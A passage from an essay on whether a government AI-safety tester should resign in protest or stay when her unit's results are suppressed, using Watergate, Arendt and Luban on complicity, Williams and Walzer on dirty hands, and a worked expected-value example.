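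The Watergate scandal offers support for both resigning and staying. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating him. Richardson refused and resigned, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left. Robert Bork, the next in line, dismissed Cox and stayed. He later said that another resignation would have crippled the Justice Department. Shapiro points out that Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both encouraged Bork to stay, and that Bork kept the prosecution team running and appointed Cox's successor. The resignations helped start the impeachment inquiry, and Bork's decision to stay helped preserve the criminal case.

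Resigning in public protest works only if the public learns the reasons. A tester who resigns over unpublished results usually cannot reveal them, because they remain classified or commercially secret after she leaves. Officials whose work is public can explain their reasons more easily. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go*, Hall Hall (2021) describes resigning in December 2019 as the British diplomat responsible for explaining Brexit to Americans. Her letter, published by CNN days before a general election, said that she no longer wished to "peddle half-truths", and any reader could compare that charge with what ministers were saying.

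Outsiders cannot interpret a resignation that comes without an explanation. Chris Fall gave no public explanation when he resigned as the US centre's director in July 2026, so nobody can count his departure as a protest or as evidence of anything else. Elizabeth Kelly left the same post soon after Trump took office in 2025, but the timing does not establish her motive.

### One tester stays and another leaves

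Suppose two equally good testers work in separate units, and both units stop publishing results but still send private reports to companies. One tester stays, and over the next year her reports lead companies to fix six serious flaws. But her reputation also makes the secrecy look respectable, so some customers become less careful, which does as much harm as leaving one such flaw unfixed.

The other resigns publicly. She has a 10% chance of persuading Congress to force publication, which would allow outsiders to get ten more flaws fixed. If an able successor arrives quickly, the successor's reports lead to five fixes. If the post stays empty, her former colleagues get only two of those five made.

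staying: 6 − 1 = 5

leaving, with an able successor: 5 + 0.10 × 10 = 6

leaving, with an empty post: 2 + 0.10 × 10 = 3

The choice depends mainly on the assumption about the successor. Leaving is better if more than four fixes would continue without her, and worse if fewer would. Changing only the loss of legitimacy, to anything from zero to two flaws, or only the chance of success, to anything from zero to 20%, would not reverse either result. Since federal hiring is slow, staying is better on these invented numbers, at least for the first year. Leaving would be better if managers stopped sending the private reports to companies, because then neither the tester nor a successor could get anything fixed.

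### Complicity and dirty hands

The calculation leaves out whether the tester does wrong by taking part. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, writing about officials in Nazi Germany, argued that obedience is support, whatever the official privately thinks. She distrusted the "lesser evil" defence because people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they chose an evil. Luban adds that officials who stay can become used to wrongdoing, and that their presence helps others get used to it too.

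Luban tests Arendt's view on two lawyers who served the Nazi regime. Bernhard Lösener helped draft the Nuremberg Laws, which stripped German Jews of their rights, and later claimed that he had protected some people by narrowing the definition of a Jew. He asked for a transfer only in late 1941, after learning of a mass murder of deported Jews. Helmuth James von Moltke, an adviser to the military high command, argued against war crimes, often alone, and sometimes changed his superiors' minds. The regime executed him. Luban accepts that officials like Moltke can do good, but Lösener's case shows how easily officials can deceive themselves. AI policy involves nothing comparable to these crimes, but people in ordinary offices can also be tempted to call any small concession a success.

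One reply to Arendt is that complicity comes in degrees. The philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, whose work Luban draws on, assess it by how bad the wrong is, how responsible the person is for contributing, how much the contribution matters and whether the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A tester who measures flaws that her managers then conceal contributes little to the concealment and does not share its purpose. She would contribute much more if she wrote a misleading summary, even if she hated doing it.

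Bilsky and Davidson (2021), in *Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, object that Luban focuses too much on individuals and neglects the structure they work in. On this view, each tester in a unit might be right that her own departure would change nothing, even though the testers together keep a misleading programme going. They could therefore talk to each other before deciding whether to stay, as the Digital Service staff evidently did.

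The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic rival will take it. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams objected that this treats George as merely a means of producing good results and ignores that he himself would be doing what he most opposes. Defenders of staying answer that his integrity does little to help the people whom the rival's weapons might kill. Clark quotes the lawyer Susan Hennessey, who similarly argued in 2016 that staying home to satisfy "ideals of personal integrity" would not make the world safer.

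In his essay on "dirty hands", also from 1973, Michael Walzer takes a position between these two. He argues that a politician may be right to do something wrong to prevent a disaster, but that it remains wrong, and a good politician will feel guilty and accept some penalty. Critics find this incoherent because an act that is right overall should give no reason for guilt. Walzer also wrote mainly about elected leaders, who can claim to act for their voters. A tester has no such mandate, so she has a weaker claim to do wrong on the public's behalf.

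Several of the advisers Clark quotes told officials to choose their limits in advance, because people adjust to what they do every day. Laura Rosenberger, a former State Department official, suggested writing them down and rereading them daily. Eliot Cohen, another former official, advised appointees to keep a signed but undated letter of resignation in their desks. Five days later, after talking with Trump's team, he withdrew the advice and told people not to join at all. A useful limit is too specific for the tester to reinterpret under pressure. An example is "I will resign if my name goes on a report that leaves out a failed safeguard test."
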